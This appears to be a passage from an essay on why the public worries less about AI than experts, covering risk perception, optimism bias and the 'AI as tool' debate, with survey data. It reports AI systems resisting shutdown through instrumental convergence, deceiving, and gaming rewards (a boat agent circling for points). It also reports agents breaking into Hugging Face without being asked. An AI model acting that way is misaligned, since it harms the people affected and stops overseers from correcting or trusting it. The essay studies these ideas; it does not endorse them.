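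A development's perceived likelihood had no significant relation to its perceived risk. People evidently did not rate risk by multiplying the probability of harm by its severity, as a risk analyst would. Perceived benefit and risk together explained over 96% of the differences in people's overall judgement of the developments, with benefit counting somewhat more than risk.

The study measured risk with a single question, so it cannot show how much of the perceived risk is dread. Research on gene editing sometimes separates the two dimensions. *Understanding the Factors Driving Consumers' Willingness to Pay for Gene-Edited Foods*, a study in China, included questions on whether the risks were uncontrollable, fatal or a threat to future generations, and others on whether they were unfamiliar or delayed. Asking the same questions about AI would test the positions suggested in the table.

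### The affect heuristic

The riskier a development seemed to the Germans, the less useful it seemed, with a correlation of −0.52 across the 71 developments. Actual risks and benefits don't obviously explain this, because dangerous technologies tend to disappear unless they are useful. Psychologists explain the pattern with the affect heuristic, the tendency to judge both risk and benefit from a single overall feeling. People who feel good about AI conclude that it is both useful and safe.

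Experiments can show that one judgement changes the other, which a correlation alone can't do. In a 2000 study, Melissa Finucane and colleagues told some participants that a technology such as nuclear power had large benefits. These participants tended to rate its risks lower, although they had learned nothing about the risks. People also linked high benefit with low risk more strongly when they had to answer quickly, as one would expect if they were relying on a feeling. A useful chatbot could therefore make AI as a whole seem safer without providing any evidence about AI's dangers.

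The heuristic doesn't explain every attitude to AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study in nine countries, found that people who saw AI as riskier were more likely to support its military use, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The paper suggests that people may want their own country to have military AI if they think rivals are developing it, or that some respondents may take "risky" to mean "important".

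AI experts link risk and benefit less closely than the public does. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) had 119 academic AI experts rate the same 71 developments as the public. In both groups, people who saw more risk in AI on average also saw less benefit, but the correlation was weaker among experts (−0.30) than among the public (−0.64). Experts also saw less risk overall than the public (+19 against +35) and more benefit (+15 against −5).

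The experts considered it much less likely than the public did that AI would destroy humanity or escape human control, so in this comparison the public was more worried about the kind of danger named in the CAIS statement. The experts were a convenience sample, recruited partly through the researchers' contacts, and more than half described themselves as well informed or having basic knowledge rather than as experts. Brauner told PsyPost, in *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks*, that the public's pessimism might reflect "German Angst" or the choice of topics.

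### Surveys that compare AI with other technologies

The EU's regular opinion survey, Eurobarometer, asks the same people about several technologies. In 2021, 61% of EU citizens expected AI to have a positive effect on their way of life over the next 20 years, compared with 92% for solar energy and 86% for vaccines and efforts to combat infectious disease, according to LINO's *Europeans strongly support science and technology* (2021). The European Commission's *European citizens' knowledge and attitudes towards science and technology* returned to the subject in September and October 2024. AI was then at 55%, towards the bottom of the list, while renewable energy was at 87% and information and communication technologies at 79%, as reported in Trust-IT Services' *The role of science communication in the EU*. Most Europeans still expected AI to do good, but they were no less concerned about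 it than about the more popular technologies.

Fewer people expected harm from AI than from GM food. In the 2019 World Risk Poll, 48% of people worldwide thought GM food would mostly harm people over the next 20 years, according to ISAAA's *Higher Income Nations See Harm in GM Food* (2020). In the 2021 poll, 28% of respondents thought AI would mostly harm people in their country and 39% thought it would mostly help, according to the Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The world is split on its trust in artificial intelligence*. The polls covered different years and somewhat different sets of countries, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain a 20-point gap.

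How reactions to AI compare with reactions to gene editing depends on the use of each. In November 2021, the Pew Research Center asked Americans about the widespread use of several technologies. It found that 44% thought driverless cars would be a bad idea for society, and 56% thought the same of brain implants that improve thinking. Only 30% thought so of editing babies' genes to reduce their risk of serious disease, though many others were unsure. This suggests that people were more wary of driverless cars, a prominent use of AI, than of a medical use of gene editing.

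Concern about AI lagged behind concern about GM food and brain implants, but not behind concern about solar energy, vaccines or gene editing. The GM food and implant figures predate ChatGPT, so the order may have changed since. Nuclear power also frightens people less than it did in the 1970s. By 2025, about six in ten Americans told Pew that they favoured more nuclear plants, while polls in 2026 found that majorities thought AI was moving too fast. The questions are too different to rank the two technologies, but the answers give little reason to think that Americans still fear nuclear power more than AI.

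### How scientists and regulators responded

Scientists have sometimes restrained a technology before most people had heard of it. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues asked researchers worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to continue. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to its estimated danger, but that the most dangerous experiments should wait. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for the research it funded. That summer, when the scientists' own pause was already over, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily stopped the riskier experiments there after heated public hearings.

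Heritable gene editing, which makes changes that children pass on to their own descendants, led to similar appeals. In 2015 an international summit declared that using it in patients would be irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society had broadly agreed. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had used it and that twin girls had been born. Berg was among the scientists and ethicists who called for a global moratorium in March 2019. A Chinese court later sent He to prison. According to Public Health Post, some holders of CRISPR patents have also imposed moratoria on certain lines of research.

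The public was more worried about GM food than scientists were. In a 2014 Pew survey, 88% of members of a large American scientific association considered GM food safe to eat, compared with 37% of the public. The EU approved no new GM crops from the late 1990s until 2004, largely because of public and political opposition. Expert restraint is therefore a poor measure of public concern, since either can exist without the other.

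In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter cited human cloning and heritable gene editing as technologies that society had paused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, but the leading companies kept training new models. Another open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", followed in July 2026, two months before the heads of several AI companies called for slower development.

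AI development is harder to pause than recombinant DNA research was in 1974. Berg's group could name the experiments that worried them, and many of the researchers depended on the same public funder. AI companies compete for customers and investors, and any company that stopped alone would fall behind. A majority of Americans supported a pause in 2023, even though most hardly worried about AI, so public opinion was not the obstacle.

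## Optimism bias

Many people want AI development slowed but don't worry much about AI, perhaps because they expect the harm to fall on someone else. Optimism bias is the tendency to expect better outcomes than the evidence warrants. Psychologists measure it in two ways. Comparative optimism means rating one's own chance of harm as lower than other people's. Absolute optimism means rating it as lower than an objective standard, such as accident statistics.

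People can rate their own risk below other people's without underestimating it, and they can underestimate it without rating it below other people's. Suppose a driver puts his own chance of a serious crash at 10% and the average driver's at 20%, while records show that 5% of drivers like him crash. He thinks he is safer than the average driver, yet he overestimates his own risk. The difference matters because nearly all the evidence about AI is comparative.

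### Comparing oneself with the average person

Weinstein (1980), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, asked 258 college students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 events with their classmates' chances. On average, they rated themselves more likely than other students to experience good events and less likely to experience bad ones. Most thought they were less likely than others to divorce or develop a drinking problem, and more likely to own a home and live past 80. Any one student may have been right, since someone who never drinks does have a lower risk of alcoholism. But the group as a whole seems to have been mistaken, because the students' true differences from their average must cancel out.

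In a second study, Weinstein had students list the factors they thought influenced their own chances of experiencing eight events. Other students who read these lists became less optimistic about the same events, though some optimism remained. Their optimism apparently came partly from failing to consider that other people had advantages too.

*Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)* (Kruger and Burrus, 2004) argues that when people compare their chances with the average person's, they focus on their own and neglect the other person's. Someone asked about a rare disease rates his risk as below average because he is unlikely to get it, although the same is true of nearly everyone. With common misfortunes, people make the opposite error and think their risk is above average. If this account is right, comparative optimism about AI should shrink, or even reverse, as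 people come to see harm from AI as common.

### The statistical objection

In *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, a critique that borrowed Weinstein's title, Harris and Hahn (2011) showed that unbiased people can produce the same results for purely statistical reasons.

Suppose an event will strike 10% of people and everyone already knows their own fate. Researchers ask them to compare their risk with the average person's on a scale from −3 (much lower) to +3 (much higher). The 90% who will escape correctly answer −3, and the 10% who won't correctly answer +3. The mean is

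0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 3 = −2.4

which looks like strong optimism, though nobody is mistaken. The true differences do cancel out. Those who escape have a risk of 0%, which is 10 points below average, and the others have a risk of 100%, which is 90 points above it. But the scale has no room for the second difference to be nine times as large as the first. If the event strikes a share *p* of people, the mean is 6*p* − 3, so the group looks optimistic about any misfortune that strikes fewer than half of them and pessimistic about any that strikes more. Kruger and Burrus's account predicts the same pattern, so finding it doesn't settle whether the cause is psychological or statistical.

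The problem arises even without perfect foresight. If 80% of people know they have a 5% risk and 20% know they have a 30% risk, the average is again 10%. The low-risk group is 5 points below average and the high-risk group is 20 points above it. If the low-risk group answers −1, the high-risk group would have to answer +4 for the answers to average zero, but the scale ends at +3.

Small samples add to the distortion. If an event strikes one person in 100, a sample of 50 people has about a 60% chance of including none of its future victims. Everyone in a sample without future victims could truthfully say their risk was below average.

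Researchers can avoid the scale problem by asking for two percentages, one for oneself and one for the average person. In the first example, 90% of people would put their own risk at 0% and 10% would put it at 100%. The mean would be 10%, the same as their estimate for the average person, and the apparent optimism would vanish. Defenders of the research point out that comparative optimism persists when researchers take account of the scale and the kind of sample. They also note that the objection applies only to group-level comparisons, not to studies that check each person's estimate against that person's own risk factors or later experience. The bias therefore seems to be real, but many older studies probably exaggerate it for rare events.

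### Learning from good news and bad news

In 2011 the neuroscientist Tali Sharot and her colleagues Christoph Korn and Raymond Dolan proposed that people stay too optimistic despite experience because they change their minds more after good news than after bad.

*The effect of induced optimism on the optimistic update bias* describes a version of the experiment that uses Japanese statistics. Participants estimate their chance of experiencing each of 40 misfortunes, with actual probabilities between 10% and 70%. After each estimate, they learn how often the event happens to an average person in similar circumstances, and later they estimate their own chance again. The statistic counts as good news if it is lower than their first estimate and bad news if it is higher. If the statistic is 30%, for example, one person might lower their estimate from 40% to 32%, while another raises theirs from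 20% to only 23%. Both started 10 points from the statistic, but the first moved 8 points and the second moved 3. Researchers call this difference optimistic updating if it appears on average across many events.

Critics have again proposed statistical explanations. An unusually high guess is often partly an accident, so the next guess tends to be lower even if the person has learned nothing. In an experiment described in *The need to control for regression to the mean*, 15 people made estimates for the same 80 events twice, half an hour apart, and received no information in between. The researchers sorted the events as if there had been feedback and applied the usual analysis. People still appeared to respond more to good news than to bad. The result fell just short of conventional statistical significance (*p* = 0.061), so it is better evidence of a possible flaw in the method than of the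 flaw's size.

Another objection came from Punit Shah and colleagues, a group that included Harris and Hahn. They argued that perfectly rational people may respond unequally to good and bad news, because a statistic about the average person doesn't replace what they know about themselves. By Bayes' rule, which specifies how new information should change a probability, such a person combines the two:

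odds for oneself = odds for the average person × strength of personal evidence

Suppose Anna believes the average risk is 20% and her own is 10% because she is healthy. Ben believes the average is 40% and his own risk is 50%. Both then learn that the average is 30%. Anna should raise her estimate to 16% and Ben should lower his to 39%. They were equally wrong about the average, and their own estimates were equally far from 30%, yet Ben should change his estimate by nearly twice as much as Anna.

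Unequal updating can be rational, but that doesn't show it was rational in the experiments. *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating* compared people's revisions with those a Bayesian would have made from the same starting beliefs. A Bayesian would have revised more after bad news, but people revised more after good news. *Optimistic update bias holds firm* (Garrett and Sharot, 2017) reported that the bias survived three further tests and appeared for positive as well as negative events.

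The dispute later turned to neutral events, which people have no reason to hope for or fear. In 2022 Burton and colleagues reported the same asymmetry for these events, which would suggest that it comes from the method and not from wishful thinking. But *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* reports a failure to replicate their result. The evidence now favours a real bias in how people revise beliefs about their own risks, although the two sides still disagree about how to measure it.

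### Expected harm from AI to oneself and to others

The most direct test of comparative optimism about AI is a Polish survey, SWPS University's *To nie mnie zastąpi AI* ("It's Not Me AI Will Replace"), of 1,029 adults online in September and October 2025. Respondents estimated the probability, from 0 to 100, that AI would negatively affect the work or private life of various people in the coming months or years. Their average estimate was 1.2 points higher for an average person in their city than for themselves or those closest to them, 2.4 points higher for an average citizen and 3.7 points higher for an average person in the world.

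These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, and they form the gradient that comparative optimism predicts, but they are small. Women's estimates were 4.9 points higher than men's overall, a larger gap than the one between respondents' estimates for themselves and for strangers on another continent. Poland Insight's *AI Won't Replace Me* describes the pattern as "clear and consistent" but gives no figures, so readers could easily imagine a much larger gap.

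Because respondents gave separate percentages, the scale problem Harris and Hahn described shouldn't explain the result. The wording may also make the bias look smaller than it is. Respondents estimated the chance of harm to themselves *or* their family and friends, which should be higher than the chance of harm to any one person. If five people each had an independent 30% chance of being harmed by AI, the chance that at least one of them would be harmed is 83%. Probably few respondents reasoned this way, but those who did would have given higher estimates for their own circle.

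Part of the gap may reflect real differences in risk, since Poles who think AI will do more damage abroad could be right. Differences in job risk don't seem to explain it, however. Nearly three in ten respondents lived on a retirement or disability pension and had less reason to fear for a job, but the researchers found no evidence that the gap varied with employment, age or education.

American polls show a somewhat similar gap. In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of October 2026, 57% called AI bad for society and 49% called it bad for themselves, according to The Pulse of NH, so at least 8% thought it was bad for society but not for themselves. The gap was about 6 to 9 points among Republicans, Democrats and independents, so it doesn't come from one party. It nearly disappears in the most negative answers, with 17% calling AI extremely bad for society and 15% calling it extremely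 bad for themselves.

Much larger gaps appear when pollsters ask about jobs:

| Survey | Society or other people | Oneself | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | 57% say AI is bad for society | 49% say it is bad for them | 8 points |
| Fox News, April 2026 | 38% say AI hurts people's daily lives | 30% say it hurts their own lives | 8 points |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | 70% expect fewer job opportunities | 30% of the employed are concerned that AI may make their jobs obsolete | 40 points |
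| Gallup, 2026 | 79% expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs | 27% of workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete | 52 points |

Tamilla Triantoro, a professor who commented on the survey for the Quinnipiac University Poll, said that people seem less willing to "picture themselves on the losing end" than to predict a tougher job market. The two questions would get different answers even if nobody were biased, so this difference may not reflect comparative optimism, although it sounds like it. If every worker expected AI to eliminate one job in ten at random, all of them should predict fewer jobs, but each should put the risk to his own job at only 10%. The difference between the two items in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) and Saad can be explained just as easily without bias, because the first asks about any reduction over ten years and the second about a worker's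 present job. When pollsters ask about society and the individual in nearly the same words, as in the first two rows of the table, the gap is only 8 points.

In Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, the share of voters who said AI hurt their own lives was 8 points lower than the share who said it hurt people's daily lives, but even this gap may not reflect optimism. Optimists should expect less harm to themselves and at least as much benefit, yet fewer voters said AI helped their own lives (26%) than said it helped people's daily lives (33%). "Hurts" exceeded "helps" by nearly the same margin in both cases, 4 points for voters' own lives and 5 points for people in general. Voters were more likely to say AI made no difference to their own lives (43%) than to people's daily lives (28%), so many apparently think AI has not affected them so far.

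An earlier poll fits the optimistic account better, though not completely. In November 2025, half of voters called AI a good thing in day-to-day life and only 37% called it good for society, according to Fox News' *Inside the 'good, bad and unthinkable' of artificial intelligence*. But the same share called it good for their mental health, which is as personal as any topic in the survey. These voters seem to have judged AI's particular uses and effects, and not to have viewed a topic more favorably just because it concerned them.

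Workers also don't treat their own occupations as exempt from AI job losses. In autumn 2025, CBS News found that employed Americans, on balance, expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own fields over the next ten years, although most felt secure in their present jobs. These views are consistent, since ten years is a long time. In September 2026, more workers told CBS News that AI would make their jobs easier than said it would make them harder, even though they tended to expect fewer jobs overall.

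Workers are also increasingly worried about their own jobs. The share who worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete about doubled between 2017 and 2026, from 13%. Saad found that workers under 45 are now much more worried than older ones (34% against 19%), and there are signs of weaker hiring for junior workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Optimistic updating may have slowed the rise in worry, but it hasn't stopped people from taking in bad news.

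Data on job losses also allow a rough check for absolute optimism. In a summer 2026 survey commissioned by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon, only about 3% of 1,250 employed Americans said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, he reported in Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026). That is far below the 30% who are concerned about their own jobs, so people don't seem complacent. The check is weak because the survey has not been peer reviewed, it left out everyone who was unemployed at the time, and workers often can't tell whether they lost a job because of AI. Past losses may also be a poor guide to future ones, and people can be concerned about a loss without expecting it.

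### Whether optimism explains the lag

Comparative optimism, the belief that harm is more likely to happen to others than to oneself, can't explain why people worry little about extinction, because if AI kills everyone, no one is spared. Older people can correctly expect to die of something else before 2100, which may make the danger feel less personal, but they aren't misjudging their own risk.

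The public as a whole could still underestimate the danger, which would be absolute optimism. Showing this would require a known probability, or at least an objective measure of how the danger is changing. Some shared dangers have such a measure. *Affective Attitudes in the Face of the COVID-19 Pandemic* found that Poles felt less threatened during the first wave while infections and hospital admissions were rising, and interpreted this as absolute optimism, though people may have just become used to the danger. There are no case counts for extinction from AI, and experts' probability estimates vary too much to replace them.

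The updating experiments don't fill this gap. Garrett and Sharot (2014), in *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk*, asked people to estimate both how common misfortunes were in the population and their own risk of suffering them. People again seemed to learn more from good news than from bad, but their prior beliefs could explain the difference in the population estimates. Only the bias about their own risk held up. Extinction is a risk to both the population and oneself, so it is unclear which result applies.

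Optimism bias would also have to be stronger for AI than for other dangers to push AI below them. If people halved their estimates of the probability of every catastrophe, the order of nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and AI would stay the same. A stronger bias for AI is conceivable, since people have lived through a pandemic and hot summers but not through an AI catastrophe. But hardly anyone alive has experienced a nuclear attack, and nuclear war still topped YouGov's lists.

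Optimism bias is a more plausible explanation of why people who consider AI dangerous don't prepare for it in their own lives. Paweł Muniak, who wrote the SWPS report, suggests that people who see AI as a problem for others will put off learning new skills and may be less willing to support preventive measures, though his survey measured neither. In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, two thirds of Americans said the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI, while 49% called AI bad for themselves. So at least one American in six wanted more regulation without considering AI bad for them personally.

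Optimism bias explains at most a small part of the lag. When the questions are closely matched, answers about oneself and about others differ by 8 points in the American polls and by less than 4 points on a 100-point scale in Poland, and some of that gap probably isn't bias. Optimism bias may weaken people's motive to act personally, but there is no good evidence that it accounts for AI's rank below nuclear war, climate change and pandemics.

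## The view of AI as a tool

People may also worry little about AI because they see it as a tool. On this view, AI does only what people make it do, so any danger comes from its users. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as an elaborate calculator has no reason to fear that it will escape human control. Some Americans who rejected the CAIS statement did so because they expected AI to stay under control.

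### From "AI is a tool" to "ordinary rules will do"

The tool view becomes an argument against urgency in four steps:

1. AI is a tool, and tools have no aims of their own.
2. Something without aims does only what people make it do, so it can't turn on them.
3. The danger therefore lies in people who misuse AI.
4. Society already has rules for dangerous tools, such as product standards, liability and criminal law, and these will be enough for AI.

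Researchers who fear loss of control usually reject the assumption that AI will have no goals. They argue that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't reach the goal if it is off. They call this instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to lead to the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation. If they are right, an AI system could resist its users even if nobody designed it to protect itself.

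A system without aims may not be obedient either. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend the tool view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Yet they mention a program steering a boat in a racing game that learned to circle forever, hitting the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. In a sense the program did exactly what people had made it do, but not what they wanted. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such failures happen. Their case depends on people's ability to stay in control, so they mainly defend the claim that ordinary rules are enough.

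That claim doesn't follow from the others. Nuclear weapons have no aims, and the danger comes from the people who build, guard and fire them, but nobody would rely on product standards to control them. They also topped YouGov's lists of extinction threats. The tool view therefore can't by itself explain why AI ranks below nuclear war. At most, it leads people to dismiss the risk of losing control of AI, and they could still find misuse alarming.

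### How Americans picture AI

*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ..." between May 2023 and August 2024. Of 11,790 usable answers, 10% compared AI to a tool such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife, 10% to a brain and 9% to a search engine. Tools, search engines, computers and libraries together made up just under a third. This is only a rough measure of the tool view, because the question was about how AI works, and a person could compare AI to a calculator and still fear how it will develop.

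Over the period, people compared AI less often to computers and search engines and more often to teachers, friends and assistants. The share of metaphors that treated AI as human-like rose by 34%. The metaphors also became warmer, so people who stopped seeing AI as a machine seem to have started seeing it as a helper, which doesn't necessarily make them more worried. Only about 2% of all answers compared it to a plant or other life form that might grow beyond human control.

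These answers predate the incidents of 2026. That September, the CBS News poll found widespread worry about AI models harming people on their own, which doesn't fit a strict tool view. But even more people worried about misuse, so the tool view may still influence which danger people put first.

### A survey of AI experts

Experts disagree about this too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with graduate-level training or work experience in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and about one in ten replied. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For five of the statements, the table gives the share of all respondents who agreed and the average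 rating in each professional group.

| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
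| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The answers formed two clusters. Experts who expected AI to remain a tool without goals also tended to think that people could always switch it off and that others overstated the risks. Field calls this the view of AI as a "controllable tool". Experts who saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to expect it to develop drives for self-preservation and to think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The clusters overlap. Since 43% of experts called catastrophic risks overstated and 77% said researchers should be concerned about them, at least one in five must have agreed with both statements.

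Safety researchers and academics differed by about half a point on whether AI will have goals, but by more than a point and a half on whether people can always turn it off. Their main disagreement seems to be about control. The comparison is unreliable, though, because there were probably only seven safety researchers (all their averages are multiples of one seventh).

Field also asked respondents how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety research, and 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Those less familiar with it tended to agree more that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23 between familiarity and agreement). Field also asked about scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people. Among experts who knew this term well or fairly well, 15% thought people could always turn AI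 off, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But a correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers, and it has other plausible explanations. People who already worry about AI have a reason to read about its dangers. Safety researchers know the terms because of their job, which they may have chosen because they were worried. Most of the sample also came from a single fellowship programme. The terms belong to a school of thought that takes these dangers seriously, so people who share its views are probably more likely to know them, and teaching them to sceptics might not change many minds.

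The survey included a small experiment on whether reading about AI risk causes concern. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts: an explanation by the AI scientist Stuart Russell of why AI might not do what people want, a dramatic near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, an older warning mostly about other technologies, or a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Respondents became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was not statistically significant. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. A few minutes of reading is also different from learning a field. Knowledge of safety concepts may still cause concern, but the survey doesn't show that it does. General knowledge of AI has no clear relationship with concern. According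 to Dreksler and colleagues, people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic, though some are more concerned about particular risks.

### The case for AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They call AI a "normal" technology, but they also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

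People who see AI as a tool expect it to change society over decades, because a new method has little effect until companies turn it into products and other organisations rearrange their work around them. Factories took nearly 40 years after the first central power station to gain much from electricity, largely because they had to be redesigned around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but workers used it for at most 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes can cause serious harm. One tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in testing but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it could partly rely on a diagnosis already made. If such failures slow adoption, regulators have time to respond.

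Narayanan and Kapoor also think control is easier than it sounds. Developers have options between trusting an AI system completely and having a person approve everything it does. They can audit the system before use, monitor it, make it stop automatically when something goes wrong, and give it access only to what its task requires. They also have a commercial reason to do so. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo did better than the more aggressive Cruise, which lost its licence.

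They apply the same reasoning to AI's risks. An AI model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud, so they would rely more on email filters than on restricting the model. They also doubt that anyone would entrust important decisions to a system that takes orders too literally. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owners would shut it down long before it could do anything worse. They acknowledge that leading AI models have already shown some deception, but treat it as an engineering problem. They call catastrophe from AI acting against human intentions a "speculative" risk, because further research might show that the true risk is zero.

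This is the best defence of the tool view because it doesn't depend on the doubtful claim that AI can't have aims. But it leaves out military AI, on the grounds that this needs a separate analysis. Germans rated warfare among AI's riskiest uses, so this is a large omission.

### The reply from the AI Futures Project

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies to Narayanan and Kapoor on behalf of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. The group expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and to become far more capable as a result. It concedes that ordinary controls might work indefinitely if AI stayed as limited as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The two sides disagree more about how capable AI will become than about what it is now.

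The AI Futures Project argues that the boldest users, rather than the most careful, set the pace of adoption. A hospital had to approve and pay for the sepsis tool, whereas any doctor can open ChatGPT. In one study the group cites, 76% of doctors had used it for clinical decisions. This is good evidence that AI can spread without an institution's approval, but those doctors were still using it as a tool. Narayanan and Kapoor's figure for working hours measures how much people rely on AI, and that reliance can stay low while the number of users grows quickly. Both sides' figures are too old to describe adoption in late 2026.

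The group agrees that control is useful, but mainly early on, while AI is roughly as capable as people. It compares very capable AI to a foreign intelligence agency. Good passwords stop ordinary criminals, but a spy service facing such an agency must also make sure that its own staff aren't working for it. Similarly, the group argues that external safeguards would not be enough against a highly capable AI system that wanted to defeat them, so developers need to ensure that it doesn't want to.

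The group also rejects the category of speculative risk. Narayanan and Kapoor give nuclear war as an example of a risk that is not speculative, but forecasters also disagree widely about how likely it is. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates of the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 ranged from 16% to 40%. The group adds that great uncertainty about a danger is no reason to act as if it didn't exist.

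That last point is convincing, but it only partly applies to Narayanan and Kapoor. They do want governments to prepare by building what they call resilience, meaning measures that help society cope with whatever happens. They oppose restricting who can build powerful AI, because this would concentrate power in a few companies. A person can therefore hold the tool view and still want action now, though probably not action that would slow AI development.

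### Experiments that change how AI is described

Metaphors can affect which policies people want. Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which people who read about crime as a virus infecting a city were more likely to favour rehabilitating criminals than people who read about it as a beast preying on the city. Calling AI an "agent" or a "rival" might similarly make people want stricter rules than calling it a "tool". There is little evidence on this, and none of the experiments below compares those descriptions and then measures support for regulation.

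The closest study is *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* by Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026). They analysed responses from 815 Americans, most of whom read about either language models or recommendation systems, in human-like or neutral wording. In one version, people read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, people answered questions such as who is responsible for harm, whether humans might lose control of AI, and whether safety testing works.

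The researchers used Bayes factors, which express how many times more probable the results are under one hypothesis than under another. When they combined the data for the two technologies, 12 of 13 outcomes, including loss of control, favoured the hypothesis that the wording made no difference. The result for the other outcome was inconclusive, as was the result on loss of control for language models alone.

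What a text said about AI mattered more. After another 97 people read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI, they had a less positive view of its impact on society (Bayes factor about 147,000) and less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor 37). A Bayes factor here is how many times more probable the results were if people's views had changed than if they hadn't, not how much their views changed. Even these articles had no clear effect on fears of losing control.

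Hou and colleagues note that small effects could build up over years of exposure, which a single session can't test. Their experiment also provides little evidence about the word "rival", because human-like language can be flattering. The human-like term for recommendation systems, for example, was "smart engines".

Other studies address the question less directly. Inie and Druga (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, showed 954 people human-like or plain descriptions of fictitious AI products and found no overall difference in trust. The FrameWorks Institute, which studies how to communicate about social issues, describes a pilot survey in *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). Each of the 250 participants read one of five definitions of AI. People focused less on AI as sentient or conscious after reading either the definition that called AI a computer process for identifying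 patterns in data or the one that said AI lacks awareness. The institute then ran larger experiments with 7,867 adults in 2022 and 2023 to measure support for policies to prevent harm from AI. In the first experiment, two messages only defined AI, in nearly the same words as the pilot, and others were about bias. Neither definition presented AI as an agent or a rival.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* compared messages about different harms rather than different descriptions of AI. Among 1,063 respondents, messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and those about existential risk had the least. Together with Hou and colleagues' results, this suggests campaigners would gain more by choosing which danger to talk about than by replacing the word "tool".

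### What users and developers see

People may see AI as a tool more because of their experience with it than because of the vocabulary used to describe it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, from September 2026, contrasts a mid-career manager with a data scientist at Anthropic. The manager uses AI as a search engine and to improve emails, and doesn't understand the fuss. The data scientist watches rapidly improving systems all day and spends evenings discussing whether AI will cure cancer or destroy humanity. These two people are illustrations, not survey findings, but company staff do work with new models weeks before the public sees them, so their warnings often concern progress that other people can't observe.

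A chatbot also feels like a tool because its answers usually affect nothing until someone acts on them. The manager reads the draft email, changes a sentence and presses send. An agent, by contrast, may carry out hundreds of actions before anyone looks. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that requiring a person to approve every action would remove much of the benefit of automation or turn the person into a rubber stamp. The more useful an agent is, the less its owner checks its work before it takes effect, and the less it feels like a tool.

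Company staff aren't necessarily better judges of the danger. Many may have joined because they already believed AI would transform the world, and they spend their time with people who agree. Axios adds that when companies warn of catastrophe while racing to build more powerful AI, critics take the warnings as hypocrisy or marketing. In Field's survey, industry respondents were the group most inclined to expect AI without goals and to call the risks overstated. There were fewer than 20 of them, and they answered before the agents of 2026 existed. Still, working with AI evidently doesn't lead everyone to reject the tool view. It may matter more whether people watch AI answer questions or watch it act for hours without supervision.

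### What the incidents of 2026 change

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, though nobody had asked them to. This doesn't prove that AI has aims of its own, because OpenAI had set the agents a task, and a defender of the tool view can say that they went beyond it without wanting anything, like the boat that circled for points.

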